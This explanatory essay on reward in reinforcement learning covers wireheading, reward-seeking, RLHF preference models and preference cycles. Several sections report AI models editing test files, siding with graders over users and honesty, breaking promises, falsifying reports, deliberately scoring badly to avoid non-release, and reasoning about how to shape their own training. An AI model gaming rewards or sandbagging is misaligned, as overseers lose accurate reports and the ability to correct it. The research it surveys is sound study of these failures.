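Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals. In this proposal, the agent picks a goal state and then receives a reward of 1 for being in that state and 0 otherwise. If it picked the goal with the highest value, it would choose the nearest easy one again and again. It therefore picks the goal with the highest *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the surprises it can expect along the way. Each step's prediction cancels against the next, which leaves a simple difference:

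$$U_g = V_g - \hat V_g$$

Here $V_g$ is the value the agent would actually obtain by pursuing goal g, and $\hat V_g$ is its current estimate. Suppose it has three goals to choose from:

| Goal | Actual value | Current estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learn to juggle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jump over the house | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent learns to juggle, and loses interest once its estimate is no longer too low. It also gains nothing by declaring every state rewarding, because it would soon expect the reward and the surprise would vanish. But it's difficult for the agent to anticipate which of its estimates are too low without already having corrected them. Gershman says the framework isn't yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

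Children's play fits the general idea. Gershman describes a study by Chu and Schulz in which four- and five-year-olds had to get a pencil from a wall. Most of those told to fetch one took a pencil within easy reach, but those invited to make it a game tended to jump for a high one. Although jumping is an inefficient way to get a pencil, it is a good way for children to learn how high they can jump.

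A single reward function can still describe an agent that chooses its own goals. As Gershman points out, one can always add the current goal to the state, just as one can add hunger, and the result is an ordinary decision problem. But self-chosen goals do refute the version of the claim in which reward is fixed and the agent learns what to want only from past rewards. Wild had presumably never found a full set of parking spaces rewarding before deciding to complete one. Novelty or surprise may have been Wild's reason for adopting that goal, but the goal itself was to complete the set. Similarly, Gershman's agent chooses juggling because of the surprises it expects, and is then rewarded for juggling.

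*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) offers a partial explanation of how an invented scoring rule becomes something a person wants. It proposes that people who learn under a complicated new goal compress it into a simple, stable reward function, which frees attention for learning, and it finds that people who process rewards faster also learn better. On Schroeder's theory, the rule becomes a desire when its scores begin to drive learning in this way. But someone who makes up a game while waiting for a bus can want to win it even if they play it only once and learn nothing from it.

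## Wanting an outcome and wanting the reward for it

Someone who makes up a game at a bus stop wants to win it. If a friend secretly wrote down a higher score for them, they would have the score but not the win they wanted. Most desires are likewise for something to be true, whereas a reward is something an agent receives. An agent can sometimes get either the desired outcome or the reward without the other.

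Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), completely separates an outcome from the experience of it. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain while the machine gives you whatever experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel, and you believe they are real. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the tank. People want to write the novel, not just feel as if they are writing it, and they want to be brave or kind, which they can't be while floating in a tank.

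Some of this reluctance may be a dislike of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. Still, if even one person understands the offer and turns it down because they want to write a novel, then at least one desire isn't for the experience of satisfying it.

### An agent that can set its own reward

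A reward need not involve any experience, but an agent can get it without the outcome in much the same way. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 at each step when its dirt sensor reads "clean" and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it works hard, the sensor reads clean 80% of the time, so this policy has a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The robot can instead spend its first step taping over the sensor, which then reads clean forever. It receives 0 for the first step and 1 for every later step, so this policy has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

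The optimal policy therefore leaves the room dirty. If the robot could also write to the part of its memory that holds the reward, it could get far more reward by storing 1,000 there at every step. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires.

The calculation is correct. But the reward function ranks policies by how often the sensor reads clean, while the owner wants the room itself to be clean.

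### Whose observations define the goal

Bowling and colleagues distinguish *subjective goals*, which are preferences over what the agent observes and does, from *objective goals*, which are preferences over what a designer observes. The agent can find the reward for a subjective goal in its own observations or compute it from them, while an outside observer supplies the reward for an objective goal.

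Subjective goals can account for refusing Nozick's offer, because agreeing to enter the machine is an action, and a history that includes it can rank below one that doesn't, however pleasant the rest is. But if others connect someone to the machine while they sleep, that person's observations and actions from then on could exactly match those of someone who really writes a novel. A preference over the agent's own histories has to rank these two lives equally, and many people wouldn't.

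A designer who can see the tank can tell the two lives apart. In the same way, if the robot's owner watches the room through a ceiling camera and bases the reward on what it shows, taping over the sensor earns nothing and cleaning is still worth 8. The Markov Reward Theorem still applies, because it concerns sequences of steps and doesn't depend on who observes them.

But the camera has the same weakness as the sensor. Suppose the robot can spend two steps fetching a photograph of a clean room and hanging it in front of the camera. This is worth 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1, slightly more than cleaning. The owner can penalise the trick if the camera shows the robot carrying the photograph, but not if the robot approaches from behind. Objective goals therefore deal only with deception that the designer can observe. The theorem also assumes that the agent receives the rewards the designer assigns,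 so it doesn't cover a robot that alters them on their way from the owner.

An objective goal determines only whose preference the reward is supposed to express, not what the agent will want. A robot trained with rewards from its owner might come to want a clean room, the rewards, or neither.

### From training to wanting

There is a short argument that such a robot will want the rewards:

1. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise reward.
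2. What a thing is trained to maximise is what it wants.
3. Therefore an agent trained by reinforcement learning wants reward.

The first premise is roughly true of the training process, which adjusts the agent's policy to raise its expected reward. The second is false as a general rule. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead, so if it wanted anything, it wanted neither the reward nor the coin.

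Such cases occur because training for reward equally trains for whatever always accompanies the reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, running right, collecting the coin and seeking reward all earn the same amount, so the rewards can't favour one of these aims over the others. This undermines the argument that the agent must want reward, but it doesn't show that the agent wants something else.

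Alex Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained with reward normally won't come to want the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the observation that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. On this view, reward shapes an agent's dispositions by strengthening whatever led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens its tendency to put rubbish in bins. If the robot later learns that the button causes reward, it need not start wanting to press the button, because it has never been rewarded for doing so. If the robot wants rubbish in bins, it may even have a reason to avoid the button, since it can foresee that pressing it once would make it want to do so again, and that it would then pick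 up less rubbish.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest value, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Someone who never tries heroin never learns how rewarding it is, so they can keep the desires that made them avoid it.

The case for expecting agents to want reward is that the reward in training rarely matches the task perfectly. Suppose that in 5 out of 100 coding tasks, the tests wrongly reject a correct solution but accept a trick. A model that aims to solve the tasks earns 95, while one that aims to pass the tests earns 100, so training favours the second aim. Højmark and colleagues add that working out what the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, will reward is useful in almost every task, so training on many tasks can keep strengthening this habit. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science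 of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which of these pressures make a trait more common during training.

Turner's story about the button is also less convincing for language models. The robot began with no thoughts about reward, but a language model is first trained on human writing, some of it about reinforcement learning. By the time its own reinforcement learning begins, it may therefore already reason about what a grader will reward, and the rewards can strengthen that reasoning. We need experiments to find out how often this happens.

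### Reward as a measure of success

According to one reply, Turner is right that agents seldom pursue reward as such, but reward does more than shape their dispositions. The states an agent tries to bring about are distinct from the measure by which it judges how well it is doing. For example, a person may aim to eat an ice cream, while the value that the brain's reward signal conveys is their measure of success.

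The main reason to think an agent needs such a measure is that some agents never stop learning. They have to choose between pursuing what they already want and trying something that may turn out better, as when someone chooses between their usual café and a new one. To choose, they have to compare the two options on a common scale. Many neuroscientists think that brains compare very different goods in this way.

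This is a good argument that the agent needs an estimate of value, but it less clearly shows that the agent must be pursuing reward in any sense. The estimate alone can guide the choice of café, with reward only correcting the estimate afterwards.

Defenders of this reply can add that a reward signal is evidence of value, not value itself, just as depth cues are evidence of distance. Wireheading then produces the evidence without the value. This account fits people quite well, since someone can enjoy a drug and conclude that the pleasure is misleading. It fits the cleaning robot badly, because the robot's learning algorithm treats the reward from a taped sensor exactly like the reward from a clean floor. Nothing in the robot corresponds to finding out that a reward was misleading. To change that, someone would have to give the robot another source of information about the room and a rule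 for when to distrust the sensor.

### Learners that plan

A *model-based* learner builds a model of its world and uses it to plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers learners that can't look up the reward an imagined plan would bring, so they have to judge plans by estimates learned from past rewards. Byrnes pictures such a learner as an agent with desires, plus a "little demon" that edits the desires whenever they fail to match the reward. The agent and the demon together tend to maximise reward, but the agent's plans aim at things in its model of the world, such as food or friendship.

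An agent that knows about its reward signal may come to want the signal itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive towards wireheading, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. Most people seem to have at most the weak drive, which the way learning works helps to explain. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. The child now predicts 1 and receives 1, so the prediction error is 0. Years later, the child learns that sweets also cause certain signals in the brain. There is no prediction error left to make those signals attractive, so the desire stays attached to the sweets. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". The reward signal may also arrive too late to receive much credit, if learning mostly credits whatever comes just before a reward.

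In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes illustrates the difference between learned value and reward with an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect change what their brains reward to match what they want.

Byrnes also points out that a desire can be about what happens along the way rather than how things turn out. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, and then pays another cent to swap it back. If the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, this is a money pump, because they have paid two cents to get back the pizza they started with. But a customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth gets something they want for the money. Similarly, wanting people to *remain* in control of an AI system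 is different from wanting them to end up in control, because a system could satisfy the second desire by taking control now and returning it later. Reward can express this distinction, because a designer can reward every step at which people are in control.

An agent can want an outcome in the world, rather than the reward for it, and still want the wrong outcome. Byrnes argues that if rewards depend only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught, so an agent will learn to avoid getting caught. More training may make this worse, because the agent's desires then fit the reward more closely, including the reward's mistakes. Stopping training early leaves the desires only loosely connected to what the designer intended. The reward can correct a bad plan after the agent carries it out, but by then the agent may have copied itself onto other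 computers.

### The reward or the outcome

Turner and Byrnes disagree with the short argument about what an agent would do if it had to choose between the outcome and the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot must pick either a dirty room with a sensor that always reads clean, or a clean room with a sensor that always reads dirty. A robot that wants reward picks the dirty room, and one that wants cleanliness picks the clean room. A robot that has only learned to push its brush along the walls will keep doing that in either room.

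This test works only if the agent understands what each option involves. An agent can also want both things, and give up a little of one for a lot of the other. An agent that picks the reward may want it as a means to something else. For instance, it may expect training to change it if it scores badly, and try to prevent that. Researchers call wanting reward for its own sake *terminal* reward-seeking, and wanting it for the sake of something else *instrumental* reward-seeking.

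Language models are also harder to test because they may recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that users and the grader wanted different things, one model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoid this problem by changing a model's beliefs before the test. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy reads that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style, while the other reads the reverse. Both then write code without any reminder of these preferences. The grader and users must prefer opposite styles because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that users like it too, and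 follow the grader to please them.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The other side can also be the company's leadership, or a fictional EU law that the researchers included as a comparison.

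They checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already did.

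They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, though the rise was smaller and less certain on some tests.

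Coding style is a trivial matter, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. The documents set the grader and the leadership against each other over whether completing the task or honesty came first:

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early stage: broke the promise | Late stage: broke the promise |
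|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

On average across the two rows, the early model did what it believed the grader rewarded 58% of the time, and the late model did so 89% of the time. A model that ignored the grader and the leadership would score 50%. Before reading any documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

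This is close to the choice between a clean room and a reading that shows a clean room, and the late model usually chose the reading. But the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the models never went through the safety training that precedes a release. The method also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because a model that wanted high scores for their own sake would give the same results as one that wanted them to avoid modification.

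### How reward hacking generalises

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A model could learn a particular hack, such as skipping difficult tests, without caring about reward in general. To find out whether hacking leads models to care about reward more broadly, Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The rewards depended only on whether the solutions passed certain tests, and both models had learned to edit the test files.

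On short Python tasks, the gap in favour of the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than the hack. The small effect in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another company's model. Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that Kimi K2.5 had absorbed the training less thoroughly.

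Training on overt reward hacking may also make models behave worse in situations that have nothing to do with graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and others that found this. Changing the training instructions to permit the hack reduces the effect but does not always eliminate it.

But reward-seeking can apparently grow without much hacking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, found that o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded during the part of its training they studied, while successful hacking remained very rare. They also gave the model some of the tests from MacDiarmid's work and found no misaligned answers.

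### What models write about being graded

Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this reasoning *metagaming*, by analogy with players who use knowledge from outside a game to decide what their characters do. A model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation in front of it. In one transcript, it considers which answers would "maximize final reward" and writes that it cares only about its grade. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training contained no such tests. Metagaming also increased on a task where the reasoning hardly changed in length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

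The effect of later safety training varied by task. On the task about falsifying a report, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But on a task where a high score would prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, which here meant deliberately scoring badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the improvement on the first task is ambiguous, because the model may have learned either to be honest for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about grading.

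Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside a model. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is good evidence that the representation helps the model earn reward. It doesn't show that the model ultimately wants reward, since a student who cares about history may also do better in an exam by thinking about the examiner.

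### Models that reason about their own training

Some models treat reward as something that will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future. It does this in tests that mention neither training nor future models.

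An agent that wanted only reward would have reason to care what its rewards reinforced only if that affected its future rewards. GLM-5.3 reasons more like the person who avoids an addictive drug. In the transcripts, the goals it protects appear to be ones it believes its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well until training ends. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed out of metagaming and reward-seeking. If so, training that encourages a model to think about its grader may eventually lead it to think about how to prevent the grader from changing it.

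OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered the risk and went ahead. It also sometimes asked that an output be excluded from training or that an attempt be given a negative reward. Taken at face value, these requests show the model choosing the outcome over the reward, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces agents that want reward. But the model may have expected readers to approve of the requests, in which case it was seeking a different kind of reward.

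## Inferring a reward from human choices

Few people could put a number on how helpful an answer is, but most can say which of two answers is better. So developers of language models collect many of these choices, fit a reward function to them, and train the language model to earn a high reward. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and the fitted function is called the reward model. The method applies the theory of reward to people by treating their choices as evidence of a reward function they already have.

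### From choices to numbers

The standard method assumes that each option has a reward, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The curve on the right is the *logistic function*. It gives a 50% chance of choosing A when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when A's is higher by 3.

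Suppose 100 people compare three answers to a medical question, A, B and C, two at a time. If 75 choose A over B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's reward is higher than B's by ln 3, or 1.10. If 75 also choose B over C, A's reward must be higher than C's by 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90 people will choose A over C. If only 80 do, no rewards fit all three results exactly, and fitting the model gives the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Those rewards are 1.72 for A, 0.86 for B and 0 for C, which predict 70, 70 and 85 choices instead of the observed 75, 75 and 80.

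With a robot, people usually compare short clips of behaviour, and the reward for a clip is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

The model makes strong assumptions. It puts all options on a single scale shared by everyone who chooses, so preferences can't be circular. A forced choice between incomparable options strains this assumption because it makes a missing preference look like an error. The model also assumes that the scale stays the same during and after training, and that people comparing clips choose by the total reward within each clip, regardless of what they expect to happen next.

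### Totals or prospects

The assumption about total reward looks doubtful when a task takes several steps. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for every step. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that a person has a 50% chance of choosing each one.

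Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose by *regret* instead. Regret here is the amount of expected reward that the van's moves gave up compared with the best possible moves, and not a feeling. If nothing is random, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{total reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

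where V* is the value of acting as well as possible from that point on. The van starts with a value of −5. Driving towards the destination leaves it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Driving away leaves it seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting this difference into the logistic function gives a 98% chance of choosing the first clip.

To compare the two explanations, the researchers needed to know people's rewards, so they supplied them. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by its average *loss*,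 the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, though neither predicted them well. When there were few choices to learn from, rewards fitted by assuming regret also led to near-optimal driving more often. With enough choices, both methods did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those pairs, it had produced worse driving than moving the van at random.

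The experiment shows how people judge behaviour against a goal that someone has given them. It doesn't show that their own goals have the form of a reward. The task also involved no chance, so it couldn't separate good decisions from good results. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has made a bad decision with a good result, and regret in its general form depends only on the decision.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) later found that the way people choose can be changed. Participants' choices fitted the total-reward model better when the screen showed each clip's total reward, and fitted the regret model better when it showed each clip's regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity had a similar effect. But when people learned the method in one game and then made choices in another, the training worked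 only for total reward. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the participants.

Choices also depend on what people expect of the machine. A short road along a cliff is best for a perfect driver, but not for a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well, and others one of it drifting across lanes and crashing. All then chose between faster and more cautious clips of legal driving. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed reliably from a third group that saw no video.

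In a simulation by the same researchers, a robot that moved at random half the time earned an average of −7.36 after training on choices made with its random moves taken into account, and −8.45 after training on choices made as if it had perfect control. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, training on the second kind of choice worked better.

People can be wrong about the world as well as about the machine. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine a person choosing between two clips of a robot on a grid. In the first, the robot takes one step to the left edge, and in the second it takes two steps towards a treasure. The person chooses the first clip because they wrongly believe that the robot will leave the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure. A learner that has an accurate model of the grid and assumes people choose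 by regret then infers that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people add the reward in a clip to the reward they expect after it, and they have the learner estimate both. The learner can then attribute the choice to the person's mistaken expectations and still infer that the treasure is the goal. They prove that this method recovers the right preferences if the person's choices fit some consistent picture of the future, even a false one, in which the effect of the starting point eventually fades.

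Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it seems to be going, and report that training based on regret improves mathematical reasoning. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret that requires people to know less about how the world works. But better training results are only indirect evidence about how people choose, because a method can improve mathematical reasoning for other reasons.

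### When a means becomes an end

Someone who judges options by where they are likely to lead will favour the means to what they want. A reward model that assumes people compare only the total reward within each option can then assign reward to those means as if they were ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that the consequences can be severe, using a problem with three states.

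A day at home is worth 0. Each day the fan looks for tickets, there is a 1% chance that they are on sale. If they are, the fan spends the next day in a queue, which is worth −1. From there, the fan can either stay in the queue or go to the concert, which is worth 20, and then home again. One round of looking, queueing and going to the concert takes 102 days on average and is worth 19, or about 0.19 a day.

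Now suppose an assistant plans the fan's days with a reward function that is correct except that it gives a day in the queue +1 instead of −1:

| Policy | True average per day | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Look for tickets, queue, go to the concert | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Look for tickets, then stay in the queue forever | −1 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The best policy under the mistaken reward is the worst possible one for the fan. This is because the fan can queue every day but can rarely go to a concert, so the small reward for queueing adds up to more than the large reward for the concert. If tickets were on sale one day in ten, a round would take 12 days and earn an average of 1.75 per day under the mistaken reward, and the assistant would send the fan to the concert.

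The paper also shows how such a mistake can arise. Suppose the fan compares a clip that goes from home to the queue with one that stays at home, and chooses the queue because the concert comes next. If the fan makes all such comparisons by what they expect to follow each clip, but the learner assigns rewards to states and assumes the fan is comparing the total reward within each clip, the learned reward for each state equals its *value*, apart from a constant. With home at 0, the queue gets 18.6 and the concert 19.8. An assistant that maximises this reward again keeps the fan in the queue. With tickets this rare, the same thing happens for any concert worth more than about 1.01.

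Something similar has happened in video games. In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward played *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute but never cures them, because it would get no more reward from a cured patient. But the theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state problem, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are.

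Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that assumes people choose by total reward when they actually choose by regret. It learns each action's *advantage*, which is its regret with the sign reversed. In the concert example, every action in the best policy has an advantage of 0, while staying in the queue has an advantage of −1.19. Maximising the sum of advantages therefore gets the fan to the concert.

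The advantage is safe because it subtracts the value of the state the fan leaves from the value of the state the fan enters. Joining the queue earns credit for progress, but staying there earns none. Comparisons between clips with the same starting state can't show whether to make this subtraction, because the starting value cancels out. So the same choices can lead to a harmless reward or a disastrous one, depending on the form of reward function the learner fits.

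This helps to explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people badly. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned advantages as rewards to add up with one that simply took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed equally well in all but 75 runs. The differences came from errors in the learned advantages. If these errors give a loop of actions a total slightly above zero, an agent that adds up rewards will repeat the loop forever.

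### Many rewards, the same choices

Subtracting the old state's value from the new one's is an example of *potential-based shaping*, the change that left the fruit-picking robot's ranking of policies intact. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They recommended the optimal value as a potential, because the best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward.

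For anyone trying to infer a reward, shaping is a source of ambiguity. With the two reward functions for the fruit tree, only one of which pays for waiting, the logistic function gives these chances of choosing the first option in each row at a discount factor of 0.9:

| Choice | Original reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for ripe fruit and pick it, or pick at once | 74% | 74% |
| One step of waiting by unripe fruit, or by ripe fruit, judged by total reward | 50% | 75% |
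| The same two clips, judged by regret | 62% | 62% |

Choices between complete histories with the same start can't distinguish the two reward functions. Choices between short clips can distinguish them only if people ignore what comes after the clip. If people choose by regret, no number of choices can distinguish the two functions.

This is compatible with the Markov Reward Theorem, which determines the rewards up to scale only if the ranking includes histories that stop early. To rank such histories, a person has to treat "wait once beside unripe fruit" as a complete history, with no fruit to come. A person who imagines the rest of the season is ranking a longer history. People's choices reveal only part of the full preference that would determine the reward.

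Human choices can also fail to reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Researchers usually compare clips of equal length, so the constant changes both totals equally. But if a task ends when the robot reaches its goal, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 makes avoiding the goal the best policy. The theorem rules out this change because the histories it covers differ in length.

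Inferring the sizes of the rewards is another problem, as Knox and colleagues show with a gamble that has equal chances of winning and losing. Losing has a reward of −10, and refusing the gamble has a reward of 0. The gamble is worth taking only if the reward for winning is more than 10. But someone who always picks the better outcome will rank winning first, refusing second and losing last whether the reward for winning is 9 or 11. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the sizes by asking people about gambles. The Bradley–Terry model instead infers them from how often people choose the worse option, which works only if people make mistakes, and make them more often when the options are close in value.

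### Preferences that go round in circles

Suppose three people rank three replies to a question about diet:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Pia | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, no single reward can give all three of these preferences a probability above 50%. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the replies equal rewards, as if nobody cared which one they got, although each person has a clear preference.

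Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some reward agrees with the majority on every pair of replies if and only if there is no such cycle. The Bradley–Terry model must also match the percentages, which it failed to do for the medical answers even though their majorities formed no cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that if there are at least three people and their rankings follow a standard random model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. Language models can produce an enormous number of replies, so some cycles seem inevitable. But a cycle among bad replies does little harm, and the theorem doesn't show how often the best replies form one.

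These cycles occur in the preferences of groups, and evidence that individuals have circular preferences is much weaker. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared the importance of different motives in pairs. About 60% never contradicted themselves. On average, only 4% of each student's sets of three comparisons were inconsistent, whereas random answers would have made about half of them inconsistent. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* likewise describes violations as relatively scarce. Someone whose tastes change slightly from day to day can also make circular choices without ever having held circular preferences. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) object to an index that labels people intransitive without modelling how their choices vary.

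So cycles are a good reason to doubt that one reward can represent a population, but a poor reason to doubt that each member has one. Disagreement causes problems even without cycles. If half the population loves jokes in answers and the other half hates them, the reward model learns the same thing as it would if nobody cared either way. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers can't identify the types of people in such a mixture from choices between pairs of answers, and need rankings of three or more.

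Some methods drop the single score. Google DeepMind's *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one reply to another. Two language models then play a game in which each is trained to produce replies that people are predicted to prefer to the other's. For the diet question, the solution is to give each reply a third of the time, because the other model then cannot win more than half of the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that the solution mixes replies only if no reply wins a majority against every other reply. If there are two replies and 51% of people prefer one of them, the model always gives that one, even though 49% prefer the other.

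Comparing replies directly also takes more computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation required by early pairwise methods grows with the square of the number of candidates. A reward model can rank 100 replies with 100 scores, but comparing them all in pairs takes 4,950 comparisons.

### Preferences that change

People's tastes change, and the system that learns from them can cause the change. Suppose a video service can keep showing documentaries to a viewer who likes them, or gradually turn the viewer into a fan of celebrity gossip:

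| Plan | Satisfaction by the original tastes | Satisfaction by the tastes at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep showing documentaries | 6 | 6 |
| Create a gossip fan | 2 | 9 |

A service that learns from each day's ratings can be rewarded for changing the viewer's tastes, even if no one intended this and the viewer would have objected beforehand. Judging everything by the viewer's original tastes removes that incentive, but it also counts against introducing someone to an opera they would come to love.

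*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models a person's reward function as changing over time, partly in response to what the AI does. It shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It also compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

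Adding the viewer's current tastes to the state lets us write a Markov reward for any of these definitions, just as adding thirst did for the hiker. But it doesn't help us choose a definition. The viewer ranks the two plans differently before and after the change, and in the formalism, the earlier and later viewers are much like two people who disagree.

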